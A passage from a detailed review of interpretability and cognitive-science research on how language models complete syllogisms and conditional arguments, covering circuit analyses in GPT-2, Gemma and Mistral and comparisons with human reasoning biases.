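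Chan and colleagues take these slips as further evidence that the models follow linguistic patterns without regard to validity. The slips count against the idea that the outliers had detected the fallacy, but they don't fit the two circuits well either, because they involve something looser than verbatim repetition. Strict induction can only promote tokens that have already occurred, so it can't produce "makes" from a prompt that contains only "made". It also can't predict "dinner" after "had" if only "lunch" has followed "had" in the prompt.

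A small model that merely copies might still do worse on the invalid form, because any of three differences unrelated to validity could make copying less reliable there. In the invalid form, the clause it has to copy is further back and is followed by a comma, whereas the target requires a full stop. The repeated name also comes second in the invalid form, but first in the valid form, as in "Ann … Sam … Ann". Franco and colleagues found that a name mover in GPT-2 small relies on different cues in these two orders.

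### Outputs without a mechanism

The experiment recorded outputs and did not examine any attention heads. It therefore supports the claim that a mechanism that ignores validity could produce most of what these models wrote, but it does not establish that the models used one. There is even less reason to conclude that they used the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues found in a far smaller model on sentences about giving.

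Other mechanisms would produce the same matches. A model that avoids restating the preceding sentence and otherwise draws on the first premise would write the target in both forms without tracking names. A model that combines the premises but treats the conditional as if it worked in both directions would also write the target in both forms.

Greedy decoding makes these possibilities harder to tell apart because it hides how strongly a model prefers its answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Sam" a probability of 90% after the valid premises, but after the invalid ones gives "Ann" 40% and "we", as the start of "we cannot say", 35%. If it completes both sentences as expected, both outputs count as matches, even though its preference was much stronger in the first case. Comparing the probabilities of whole conclusions would reveal such a difference.

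The 15,200 prompts are also less varied than their number may suggest. They vary the names and predicates but contain only one kind of first premise and two kinds of second premise. They show that the behaviour is stable across subject matter, which both the copying account and the inference account would predict. Chan and colleagues did not run E6, which would have been a harder test of the inference account because neither usual reading of "or" makes its conclusion valid.

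The word "Therefore," signals that a conclusion follows, but in E5 a careful reasoner has little to conclude. They could repeat that Sam made dinner, state a tautology or say that nothing follows about Ann, but writers seldom put "Therefore," before any of these. A model that detected the fallacy might still predict "Ann had lunch", because someone who writes "Therefore," probably goes on to draw some inference, even a bad one.

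Often the inference isn't even that bad, since affirming the consequent can be a reasonable guess. Let A stand for "Ann had lunch" and S for "Sam made dinner". If the conditional is certain, S has probability 1 given A, and Bayes' rule gives

P(A | S) = P(S | A) · P(A) / P(S) = P(A) / P(S)

Since P(S) is at most 1, learning S cannot make A less likely, and usually makes it more likely. For instance, if A starts at 50% and S at 60%, learning that Sam made dinner raises the probability that Ann had lunch to 83%. This is not proof, but people write "therefore" on weaker evidence.

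In one experiment in *Reasoning beyond clicks*, 20 people read a conditional and a fact, then typed whatever they would conclude in everyday life. The conditionals varied in how probable the consequent was given the antecedent. Base models could complete the same items, and the participants' answers would provide a human baseline for free completions as well as for judgements of validity.

### "If" and "if and only if"

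Whether E5 is a fallacy depends on what "if" means, and people often read more into it than logicians do. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) describes four interpretations of "if P then Q".

| Interpretation | What "if P then Q" amounts to | Modus ponens | Affirming the consequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | False only when P is true and Q is false | Valid | Invalid |
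| Defective | As above, but irrelevant when P is false | Valid | Invalid |
| Biconditional | P and Q are both true or both false | Valid | Valid |
| Conjunction | P and Q are both true | Valid | Valid |

Logicians favour the material interpretation. On the biconditional interpretation, E5 has the same first premise as E4, and "Ann had lunch" follows. It also follows on the conjunctive interpretation, as in E3.

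In earlier research that Attridge and Inglis cite, about 100% of people drew the modus ponens inference from abstract conditionals, and about 75% affirmed the consequent. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* used a shorter test with two items of each kind. Participants answered 94% of the modus ponens items correctly but only 18% of the affirming-the-consequent items. In a comparison study the figures were 97% and 37%. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* notes that, given "if P then Q" and "Q", people accept "therefore not P" less often than "therefore P", although both are invalid.

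The biconditional reading is even stronger with everyday promises. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested 313 speakers of Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but he didn't mow it. Asked whether Paul got the money, people answered "no" to items of this type more than 88% of the time, as if Mary had said "only if". But for sentences like "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", 57% of answers treated the pizza as being there whether or not the listener was hungry. Eight of the 25 models in the study applied the biconditional reading to both types of sentence.

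A base model learns from text by people who reason in these ways. If most of them would infer "Ann had lunch" from "Sam made dinner", a good predictor of their writing should do the same. It could do this by copying, by imitating a common human inference, or by combining the premises correctly after interpreting "if" as "if and only if". The 13 models' outputs don't show which. Chan and colleagues' main conclusion still holds, since a model that reproduces popular inferences isn't producing them because they are valid. But the results give less support to the claim that the models' procedure ignores the logical words in the prompt.

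### Validity inside a model

A model may also contain information about validity that has little effect on the text it produces. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) looked for such information in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. Unlike the 13 base models, these two were instructed to read a two-premise argument and answer 1 if it was valid or 2 if it was invalid.

The 10,720 arguments covered modus ponens, affirming the consequent and two forms with a negated second premise. These two are modus tollens, which denies the consequent and is valid, and denying the antecedent, which is invalid. To judge validity, a model therefore has to check both which part of the conditional the second premise refers to and whether the premise affirms or denies it.

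Kean and Boix-Adsera searched each layer for the smallest set of directions in the residual stream that preserved the model's answers when they replaced everything else with an average. They needed very few in the middle layers. Two dimensions out of 4,096 were enough at layer 22 of Qwen, and one out of 3,840 was enough at layer 21 of Gemma. Removing only those dimensions reduced average accuracy on new arguments from 99% to 51%, where guessing would give 50%. For arguments built from made-up words, accuracy fell from 97% to 51%.

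Removing the same logic dimensions barely changed the models' next-token predictions on a passage from Wikipedia. When the researchers kept only those dimensions, the models could still judge arguments, but their text predictions became far worse. Judging validity and continuing ordinary text can therefore depend on largely separate information within one layer, and a model's completions may be a poor guide to what it represents.

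This shows what is possible, but it does not transfer directly to Chan and colleagues' models. A model might compute validity only when a prompt asks for it. The Wikipedia passage was also not a set of arguments, so the result does not show whether the logic dimensions affect the word after "Therefore,".

Findings about internal representations can also be misleading. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The probes separated deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy, but differences in the problems' format explained the whole effect. Kean and Boix-Adsera guarded against this more carefully by using one instruction for every argument and testing phrasings that had played no part in the search. They also checked that removing the dimensions in the middle layers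 didn't stop the models from answering with a 1 or a 2, though it did at the last layer they examined in Qwen.

In one of Kean and Boix-Adsera's control tasks, models read statements such as "All cumps are plints" and then answered whether a named individual belonged to some category. In an early version, every question with the answer "false" named a category that was missing from the premises. A model could therefore answer all 800 questions correctly without deduction, by checking whether the category had appeared. Qwen scored 99.8% on this version and 73.6% after the researchers removed the clue.

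### The argument from the training objective

Chan and colleagues use the experiment to support a broader argument about what base models learn to do. After training a base model to predict text, developers usually post-train it to answer requests helpfully. One common method, instruction tuning, trains the model on pairs of requests and good responses, with the loss computed only on its predictions of the response. Preference tuning trains the model to make the responses people prefer more probable than the ones they reject.

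Chan and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate a system on what it learned to do. They compare base models to image classifiers that have learned to tell benign tumours from malignant ones. If someone tested how well these classifiers predict patients' gender and found that they did worse with older patients, it would be a mistake to conclude that such classifiers have an age bias in predicting gender, because nobody trained them to predict it. Chan and colleagues say that a base model's completion of E5 is likewise not a reasoning error, because calling it a fallacy assumes that the model was trying to reach a valid conclusion.

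Their criticism applies to work such as *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023), which compared models from Google's PaLM 2 family with people and found that some of the models' mistakes resembled human biases. Chan and colleagues would say that a base model's invalid answer might be a failed attempt at logic or no attempt at all. They call this uncertainty the instruction-following confound.

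Chan and colleagues argue that good training data do not necessarily teach correctness, because good textbooks contain deliberate errors. A base model might continue a multiple-choice question with "C. The answer is incorrect because…", as a textbook would. A researcher who automatically extracts the "C" would record a wrong answer, although the full text is correct. Chan and colleagues found passages of this kind in the training data for OLMo 2, including a demonstration of a common mistake about supply and demand.

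This is a convincing objection to extracting single tokens and scoring them as answers, but a weaker argument that base models' valid conclusions are coincidental. The tumour analogy relies on a patient's gender contributing little to the diagnosis, whereas validity does help to predict text. A model that can detect an incorrect answer can better predict even the phrase "The answer is incorrect because".

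Eisape and colleagues also found that larger PaLM 2 models were more logical than smaller ones, and more logical than people. If validity were unrelated to prediction, there would be no obvious reason for it to improve with model size. The improvement doesn't establish inference, since it could come from learning better surface patterns, but calling the models' validity "coincidental" seems too strong.

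The two kinds of training also differ less than the term "objective" suggests. Instruction tuning, as Chan and colleagues describe it, still trains the model to predict the next token. It differs in the text the model predicts and in the special markers indicating that a successful response should follow. If predicting curated answers can make a model sensitive to validity, predicting mathematics textbooks might too, though less reliably.

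### Mixed data, steering and benchmarks

Chan and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that the boundary between base and post-trained models is blurred, because developers often mix instructions and worked solutions into the original training data. Chan and colleagues accept this but reply that pre-training gives a noisy signal because it doesn't deliberately exclude faulty reasoning, whereas post-training data consist of examples that someone selected for success. This makes the difference between base and post-trained models one of degree rather than kind. How strongly a base model favors correctness then depends on its training data and could vary among the 13 models.

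Another objection is that researchers can steer a base model into following instructions or reasoning at length by adding vectors to its activations. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), by Venhoff and colleagues, describes a hybrid in which the base model writes every token and a classifier derived from a "thinking" model (one that has learned to reason at length before it answers) decides when to add which vector. If the hybrid performs as well as the thinking model, the base model presumably already had the necessary abilities.

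Chan and colleagues welcome such methods as a way to control for the confound, much like instruction tuning. The comparison fits because Venhoff and colleagues optimised their steering vectors to make the base model predict the thinking model's next tokens. This steering is itself a small amount of training towards good reasoning, so successful steering would not show that the unsteered model reasons when it completes E1.

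Other evidence suggests that a base model can contain a representation without using it the way a reasoning model does. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examines backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of thought for another. A vector computed from the base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack but did not have this effect on the base model. This fits Chan and colleagues' warning that a post-trained model may not use the same mechanisms as a base model, even when the two share representations.

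The last, practical objection is that a base model's benchmark scores often predict how well it will do after post-training. Chan and colleagues don't dispute this, but point out that a later improvement may reflect better reasoning, better instruction-following or both. In their view, giving a base model a few solved examples in the prompt does not settle the matter, since the model may only imitate the examples' format or how often each answer occurs.

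They recommend studying reasoning mainly in post-trained models, but this has its own complications. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found that the advantage of instruction tuning in mathematics was unstable and depended heavily on how the models were evaluated. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) also found that instruction-tuned models were still biased towards calling arguments valid when their conclusions were true in the real world.

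Base models are the better choice for questions about what a model learns from predicting text. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses only base models, on the grounds that instruction tuning changes the next-token distribution and would confound the analysis.

The same distinction matters for research on circuits. Chan and colleagues list five studies of reasoning circuits or pathways, including *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, and all five used only base models. Their objection applies to any such study that claims to explain how post-trained models reason. But researchers can also ask the narrower question of which components cause a base model to write one conclusion and not another. They can answer it with patching and ablation, without assuming anything about what the model is trying to do.

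## Syllogism completion in GPT-2 medium and other small models

Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas used patching and ablation to study how a base model completes a syllogism, an argument whose two premises share a middle term. The main example in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* is "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", which should continue with "C". The researchers counted an answer as correct if the model gave "C" a higher probability than the middle term, "B", so chance accuracy was 50%.

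Kim and colleagues sampled letters at random and used each set of three in six different orders, giving 90 prompts. They also built prompts from ordinary words. Average accuracy across letters and words rose by 439% from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters. GPT-2 small must therefore have scored below 19%, so it usually preferred the middle term. GPT-2 small almost always outputs the unrepeated name in the IOI task, so its name-tracking circuit does not automatically carry over to syllogisms. They chose GPT-2 medium for their circuit analysis.

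### From "B" to "C" in four stages

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 16 heads. The circuit works as follows.

1. **Early repetition favours B.** At the final "are", heads 9.9, 11.1 and 12.1 attend to the first B and raise its score. They behave like induction heads that match two tokens instead of one: "A are" occurred in the first premise, and "B" followed it. Kim and colleagues call this long induction.
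2. **Induction heads register that B has occurred before.** Heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2 work at the second B and attend to the token after the first one.
3. **Head 11.10 suppresses B.** It works at C in the second premise, attends to the B just before it, and adds a signal to C's position that lowers the score of "B".
4. **Mover heads deliver C.** At the final "are", heads 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 attend to C and copy what they find there. Head 19.1 attends to A and the second B and works against the middle term. "C" then overtakes "B", although two other late heads, 17.2 and 23.10, still favour "B".

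Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction, because the later stages undo the preference for "B" that the first stage creates.

The researchers used two kinds of corruption. In middle-term corruption, they replaced the second B with a new letter, then patched in activations from the original prompt. Patching heads 11.10 and 19.1 had the clearest positive effects. Patching the residual stream showed that the relevant information moved from the second B to C at around the layer of head 11.10, and path patching linked that head to the four induction heads.

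All-term corruption replaces every letter but keeps the pattern, and scoring still uses the original letters. This identifies heads that carry information about particular letters. Nine heads had effects more than two standard deviations above the average. These are the movers in stages 1 and 4.

The researchers also used head 11.10's weights to calculate how attending to each of the 26 letters would affect the output. Attending to a letter strongly lowered that letter's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which does this for almost the whole vocabulary. In 78% of cases where that head attended strongly to a token in ordinary web text, the token was among the ten it suppressed most. Suppressing a word that has already appeared is therefore useful even in text that contains no argument.

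### The same heads in other tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) traces the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, so we can compare individual heads. In the paper's example, Matthew and Robert have fun at school and Robert then gives someone a ring, so the model should name "Matthew" as the recipient.

| Stage | IOI circuit | Syllogism circuit |
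|---|---|---|
| Early repetition | No counterpart | 9.9, 11.1 and 12.1 favour "B" |
| Registering the repeat | Duplicate-token and induction heads, including 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9 | 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2 |
| Suppression | 12.3, 13.4 and another head in layer 13 steer the movers away from "Robert" | 11.10 lowers the score of "B" |
| Delivery | Movers including 14.14 and 15.14 copy "Matthew", and 19.1 lowers "Robert" | 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 copy "C", and 19.1 works against "B" |

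The two circuits differ most in how they suppress the repeated item. The IOI inhibition heads act at the last word and change where the movers attend, whereas head 11.10 acts earlier in the prompt, at C, and changes the information the movers read there. But both circuits detect a repeated token and make it less likely to be the answer. None of the stages that Kim and colleagues describe involves the meaning of "all".

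At least six of the 14 heads in the syllogism circuit also belong to the IOI circuit. Merullo and colleagues also traced how GPT-2 medium continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next number should be above 32. Seven of the 14 heads are in that circuit too, including all four induction heads from stage 2. Half of the heads in the syllogism circuit therefore seem to be ones that GPT-2 medium uses whenever a prompt contains a repetition.

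The movers can also copy answers that the model selects in a different way. In another of Merullo and colleagues' tasks, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. Each colour occurs once, so counting the colours doesn't help. The movers instead use the second mention of "pencil" to find the answer. Of the most important heads, 78% are the same as for IOI. The inhibition heads gave no useful signal, and GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of the answers right. When the researchers forced three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

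The suppression and copying heads can therefore work with any selection method that supplies the right signal. For example, they could output a conclusion that an earlier part of the model had derived from the premises. In the syllogism circuit, however, the only signal researchers have traced so far is that B has occurred before.

### Ablation, words and beliefs

The circuit remained necessary and sufficient when Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers or changed "All … are" to "Each … is". Neither change affects which term has occurred only once, so a copying mechanism would also work on the altered prompts.

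Showing that a circuit is necessary for a task is also weak evidence that it is specific to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI and Boolean logic, in several models with up to 4 billion parameters. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and type. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. The average difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. MLP blocks accounted for much of the overlap between circuits, so circuits made up of attention heads may be more task-specific.

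The evidence for sufficiency rests on average logit differences, although GPT-2 medium got a third of the letter prompts wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that circuits can fail to reproduce a model's errors even when these are common. In a test with science questions, a Gemma 2 model gave wrong answers to 38% of the examples used to find the circuit. One small circuit reproduced 80% of the model's correct answers but only 54% of its errors. Near-ties explained only part of the gap on some of these questions.

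To make the word prompts, Kim and colleagues combined general statements from a knowledge base and used GPT-4 to sort the resulting arguments by whether their premises were true. One belief-consistent argument is "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are mortal." One belief-inconsistent argument is that all pilots are people and all people are blond, so all pilots are blond.

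Removing the letter circuit reduced performance on both sets, so it was necessary for both. The circuit alone recovered much of the model's performance when the premises were true, but not when they were false. Kim and colleagues infer that other heads, which carry knowledge about the world, also influence the answer.

They tested this by changing the subject of the syllogism. Whether the argument is about men or some other group should not affect the choice between "mortal" and "humans". With words, the change lowered the logit difference by 0.66 on average, with a spread of ±1.27. With letters, the average change was 0.00, but the spread was ±0.64. The subject letter therefore affected individual answers, even though the effects cancelled out on average.

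People show belief bias when they judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports significant belief bias in most of the models tested. Neither account of the syllogism circuit predicts this effect, because reasoning from the premises alone and tracking only repetition should both be unaffected by whether people are really blond.

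### Pythia, Llama, Qwen and the original interpretation

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on other sizes of GPT-2 and on Pythia, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models. They found similar patterns of suppression and information movement, but also some differences. In GPT-2 small, the results of all-term corruption were reversed, which they attribute to the model's low accuracy. GPT-2 XL did worse than smaller versions on letters and better on words, and more heads contributed in complicated ways as models grew. In at least one model from another family, the suppression head worked at the last word, as the inhibition heads do in the IOI circuit, instead of at C.

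The researchers chose each model's suppression head by hand, using its patching score and its place in the expected pattern, so the similarities are weaker evidence than if an independent search had found the same mechanism. A fine-tuned version of GPT-2 medium had almost the same activation patterns as the original, which suggests the circuit came from pre-training.

Their interpretation falls between the copying and inference accounts. They conclude that language models learn reasoning mechanisms that do not depend on content and that transfer between forms of syllogism. But they don't think these mechanisms consist of abstract logical rules, and they contrast the circuit with how people would use such rules. They acknowledge that they studied a narrow set of templates and focused on how the middle term links the premises.

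The results for letters and numbers support the claim that the mechanism does not depend on content, at least when the content has little meaning. Whether the mechanism counts as reasoning depends on what a correct answer in this task is evidence of.

### The answer that occurs only once

In "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", A and B each occur twice, and C, the expected answer, occurs once. The same is true of every syllogism in this format, because the middle term occurs in both premises and the prompt repeats the subject at the start of the conclusion.

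A rule that outputs the term that has occurred only once would also give the scored answer for invalid syllogisms. Logicians classify syllogisms by the position of the middle term and by whether each statement has the form "all", "no", "some" or "some … not". This gives 256 possible forms, of which only 24 are valid (*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026), and the rule would give the scored answer in all 256. High accuracy on valid syllogisms therefore cannot show that a model is sensitive to validity.

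People also make errors that fit this rule. In an example from Eisape and colleagues, the premises are "No artists are bakers" and "All bakers are chemists." The vast majority of people wrongly conclude that no artists are chemists, which ends with the term that has occurred only once. They also favour conclusions that run from A to C when the premises run from A to B and from B to C, although the order of the premises makes no logical difference.

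Middle-term corruption doesn't separate the two accounts either, because it removes both the repetition of B and the link between A and C. An inference mechanism should then favour "B", and so should long induction, because there is no repeat of B to trigger suppression.

A more informative control would be "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are". B still occurs twice and C once, but nothing follows about how A relates to C. For example, all cats and all dogs are mammals, but cats are not dogs. A valid syllogism needs at least one premise about every member of the middle term, which is B in this case, and neither premise is about every B.

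If a model still preferred "C", copying would be only one possible explanation. *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (2024) describes conversion errors, in which a reasoner takes "All A are B" to mean "All B are A". A model that made this mistake with "All C are B" could reach "C" by combining the premises. A preference for "B" would also be hard to interpret, because the control changes the order of the terms as well as the logic. Kim and colleagues' results for other valid forms suggest that order matters a lot.

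### Fifteen valid forms

The researchers tested GPT-2 medium on the 15 syllogism forms that are valid without assuming that the things mentioned exist. They also checked whether the circuit for the original form, called Barbara, was necessary and sufficient for each of the others.

| Figure | Form | Premises | Conclusion to complete with "C" | Accuracy | Barbara circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
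| 1 | Barbara | All A are B. All B are C. | All A are | 0.67 | Necessary and sufficient |
| 1 | Celarent | All A are B. No B are C. | No A are | 0.59 | Necessary |
| 1 | Darii | Some A are B. All B are C. | Some A are | 0.43 | Necessary and sufficient |
| 1 | Ferio | Some A are B. No B are C. | Some A are not | 0.18 | Necessary |
| 2 | Baroco | Some A are not B. All C are B. | Some A are not | 0.24 | Neither |
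| 2 | Festino | Some A are B. No C are B. | Some A are not | 0.09 | Neither |
| 2 | Cesare | All A are B. No C are B. | No A are | 0.08 | Neither |
| 2 | Camestres | No A are B. All C are B. | No A are | 0.04 | Neither |
| 3 | Datisi | Some B are A. All B are C. | Some A are | 0.84 | Necessary and sufficient |
| 3 | Disamis | All B are A. Some B are C. | Some A are | 0.68 | Necessary and sufficient |
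| 3 | Ferison | Some B are A. No B are C. | Some A are not | 0.53 | Necessary |
| 3 | Bocardo | All B are A. Some B are not C. | Some A are not | 0.22 | Necessary |
| 4 | Dimaris | All B are A. Some C are B. | Some A are | 0.68 | Necessary and sufficient |
| 4 | Fresison | Some B are A. No C are B. | Some A are not | 0.53 | Necessary |
| 4 | Camenes | No B are A. All C are B. | No A are | 0.24 | Neither |

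A model that followed only the once-only rule would score close to 100% on every form. So would a model that relied only on logical inference, since all 15 conclusions are valid. GPT-2 medium scored below 50% on eight forms, so neither account can be the whole explanation.

Average accuracy was 0.47 for figure 1, 0.11 for figure 2, 0.57 for figure 3 and 0.48 for figure 4. It was 0.29 across the eight forms in figures 1 and 2, and 0.53 across the seven in figures 3 and 4. Competing repetition could explain part of this pattern. Every prompt begins with the premise about A. In figures 1 and 2, that premise puts A before B. Long induction can therefore repeat an earlier statement about A that ends in B. In figures 3 and 4, B comes before A, and a full stop follows A.

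The figures also differ in other ways. All the valid forms in figure 2 have negative conclusions, and GPT-2 medium did much worse on negative conclusions overall (0.27, against 0.66 for affirmative ones). Some forms, however, differ only in the order of terms within a premise. "Some A are B" means the same as "Some B are A", and "No A are B" means the same as "No B are A". Four pairs of forms differ only by this kind of reversal in the first premise:

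- Darii scored 0.43 and Datisi 0.84.
- Ferio scored 0.18 and Ferison 0.53.
- Festino scored 0.09 and Fresison 0.53.
- Camestres scored 0.04 and Camenes 0.24.

The two versions in each pair have logically equivalent premises and the same conclusion, but accuracy was 20 to 44 percentage points higher when B came before A. A computation that depended only on logical form would be equally accurate on both.

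Reversing the second premise had a less consistent effect. Accuracy fell from 0.59 for Celarent to 0.08 for Cesare, and from 0.18 for Ferio to 0.09 for Festino. But it was 0.53 for both Ferison and Fresison, and 0.68 for both Disamis and Dimaris. The order of the second premise therefore mattered only when the first premise put A before B. This fits the idea that something must offset the model's early bias toward "B", and that this offset is stronger when C follows "are".

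Exact repetition doesn't explain all the results. Ferio and Festino prompts end in "not", which doesn't appear earlier in the prompt, so the model would need a looser tendency to repeat what the first premise said about A. In Bocardo, "C" follows "are not" in the second premise and should be easy to copy, but accuracy was only 0.22. Baroco should be the hardest form in figure 2 because "B" follows "A are not", but it was the easiest.

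The scoring also treats "B" as an error even when it is a valid answer. In Barbara, "all A are B" is a premise, so it follows trivially. The same kind of restatement is valid in eight of the 15 forms. In the other seven, "B" does not follow, so a model sensitive to validity should have more reason to choose "C". GPT-2 medium instead chose "C" less often in those seven forms (32%) than in the other eight (48%). Term order and negation could account for this difference, but the model also favoured "no A are B" on 92% of Cesare prompts, even though the first premise is "all A are B".

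The circuit's transfer between forms is also limited. It was sufficient for all five forms with affirmative conclusions and for none of the ten with negative ones. Kim and colleagues emphasise that it was necessary and sufficient for every form with an accuracy of at least 60%, but only four forms reached that accuracy. They tested transfer only from Barbara to the other forms. Rai and colleagues tested both directions for 136 pairs of variants of other tasks, and circuits transferred both ways in 43 pairs, only one way in 86 and neither way in seven. A circuit found on Datisi, where long induction has no earlier "A are" to match, might differ from Barbara's.

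The same table suggests a better control than "All C are B". Swapping the quantifiers in Darii gives "All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are". This version is invalid because the B that are C might not include any A, but every letter stays in place. If a model preferred "C" more strongly in Darii than in this version, neither the number of times each letter appears nor the order of the terms would explain the difference.

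### "True" and "false" in GPT-2 small

Saraipour and Zhang (2025), in *From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms*, studied a different kind of argument in GPT-2 small. Their simplest prompt is "Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is", which should continue with "true". The model favoured the correct truth value over the opposite by an average logit difference of 1.86, or odds of about 6 to 1.

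Five heads, which the researchers call truth heads, attend to the truth value in the prompt and copy it. One of them, 9.9, is also a name mover in the IOI circuit. On their own, the five heads gave a logit difference of 1.93, slightly more than the whole model. Saraipour and Zhang interpret some of their attention patterns as evidence that the model understands the two statements to be equivalent. But the prompt contains only one truth value, so copying it gives the right answer whether or not the heads use the word "matches". Changing the input from earlier heads also had little effect on the truth heads, so they probably didn't rely on an earlier comparison of the two statements.

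A harder version adds "Statement C is false" before the final sentence. Both truth values now occur once, so the model has to choose between them, and it still favoured the correct one by 1.31. But in the researchers' example the correct value comes first, so a preference for the first value could give the same result.

Copying alone cannot explain how GPT-2 small completes a third version: "Statement A and statement B are opposites. Statement A is true. Statement B is". The answer, "false", does not occur in the prompt, but the model scored it an average of 1.21 higher than "true". Several heads lower the score of "true", including head 10.7, which is described in *Copy Suppression*. MLPs then raise the scores of both truth values, which leaves "false" ahead. Saraipour and Zhang call this a mechanism for negation.

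The model does less well when the prompt says that statement A is false, often answering "false" again instead of "true". This may be because the word "opposites" makes "false" more likely whatever the prompt says about statement A. If so, the model responds to a logical word without computing what the word implies, which neither simple copying nor inference would predict.

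## Truth values from rules and facts in models of 7 to 27 billion parameters

In the syllogisms given to GPT-2 medium, the expected letter was always the one that occurred only once. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) designed a logic problem in which counting letters gives the wrong answer. They then traced how three much larger pre-trained models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B, solve it.

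### Why counting letters fails

Each problem has two rules, three facts and a question. In one problem, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the facts are "A is true", "B is false" and "D is true", and the question is what truth value C has. Several solved examples with other letters come first. They teach the model to write a short proof before the value, in this case "A is true. A or B implies C; C True."

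The researchers focused on the first letter of the proof, which the model must choose before writing anything. A, B, C and D each occur twice in the problem and E occurs once. A rule that outputs the unrepeated letter would therefore give E, which belongs to the wrong rule and is a conclusion, not a fact. Suppressing repeated letters doesn't help either, because A and B are repeated equally often. Strict induction also fails, because the prompt ends in "Answer:" and induction would promote a letter that began the proof in one of the solved examples.

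Small changes to the problem change the correct first letter:

| Rule in question | Facts | First letter of the proof | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B implies C | A is true, B is false | A | C is true |
| A or B implies C | A is false, B is true | B | C is true |
| A and B implies C | A is true, B is false | B | C is undetermined |
| D implies E | D is true | D | E is true |

The first three rows have the same letters in the same places. With "or", one true premise proves C, so the proof includes the true one. With "and", one false premise means the rule doesn't establish C, so the proof includes the false one. C is then undetermined, not false, because it might be true for another reason.

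In the original problem, a model needs both the rule about C and the facts to arrive at A. The rule narrows the choice to A and B, and the facts list A and D as true, so only A fits both. Hong and colleagues always made D true in the test problems for the two smaller models. If D had been false, a model could have picked the only true letter without finding the right rule.

The rest of the proof is easier. The model can copy the rule from the prompt. In all eight combinations of rules and truth values that the researchers list, the final value is "true" if the cited facts are true and "undetermined" if they are false. All the mistakes the models made on "or" problems were in the first letter.

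### Accuracy and what guessing would give

Mistral-7B solved 70% of the problems with an "or" rule, and Gemma-2-9B solved about 83%. Both models did worse on "and" rules, so the researchers studied them only on "or" rules. Gemma-2-27B scored 86% on the full problem, which includes both connectives, although an appendix to *A Implies B* describes its accuracy as nearly perfect.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose A and B are each equally likely to be true or false, and a model finds the right rule but then picks A or B at random. When their truth values differ, it will be right half the time. When both are true, either choice is correct. When both are false, the proof cites both facts, and the order may or may not matter for the score. The model would therefore begin correctly between 63% and 75% of the time, a range that includes Mistral's 70%. Mistral clearly found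 the right rule in most cases, since it scored 96% on questions about the one-premise rule, but its 70% doesn't show that it used the truth values of A and B.

A similar calculation shows why the discrepancy in Gemma-2-27B's reported accuracy matters. Suppose that half of the questions concern the two-premise rule and that half of those rules contain "and". A model that ignored the connective and always cited a true fact if there was one would still begin 87.5% of its proofs correctly. "Nearly perfect" accuracy would rule out such a model, but 86% would not. In both cases, the evidence that the models use truth values and connectives has to come from interventions.

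### Four kinds of heads in Gemma-2-9B

To find the heads responsible, Hong and colleagues made pairs of prompts that differed only in the question. One asked about C, for which the model should output "A", and the other asked about E, for which it should output "D". They patched each head's output from one run into the other and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between the two letters. They then separately patched each head's query, keys and values (the content it carries over).

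The circuit in Gemma-2-9B has 13 heads of four kinds.

1. Rule-locating heads (19.11, 21.7, 22.5 and 23.12) work at "C" in the question and look for the rule that ends in "C". Head 19.11 gives more than 85% of its attention to that earlier "C". Patching its query changed the answer strongly.
2. Rule-moving heads (20.7, 23.6 and 24.15) work at the colon after "Answer" and bring the information about the rule there. Head 23.6 gives about 50% of its attention to the letter in the question, five times as much as to any other token. Patching its values had a large effect, but patching its query or keys did not. It therefore looks in the same place whatever the question is, and only the content it finds there changes.
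3. Fact-processing heads (24.5, 25.7, 26.0 and 26.12) also work at the colon. Head 26.12 gives about 60% of its attention to the sentence that states the relevant fact. Patching its query had a large effect, so the question influences which fact it selects.
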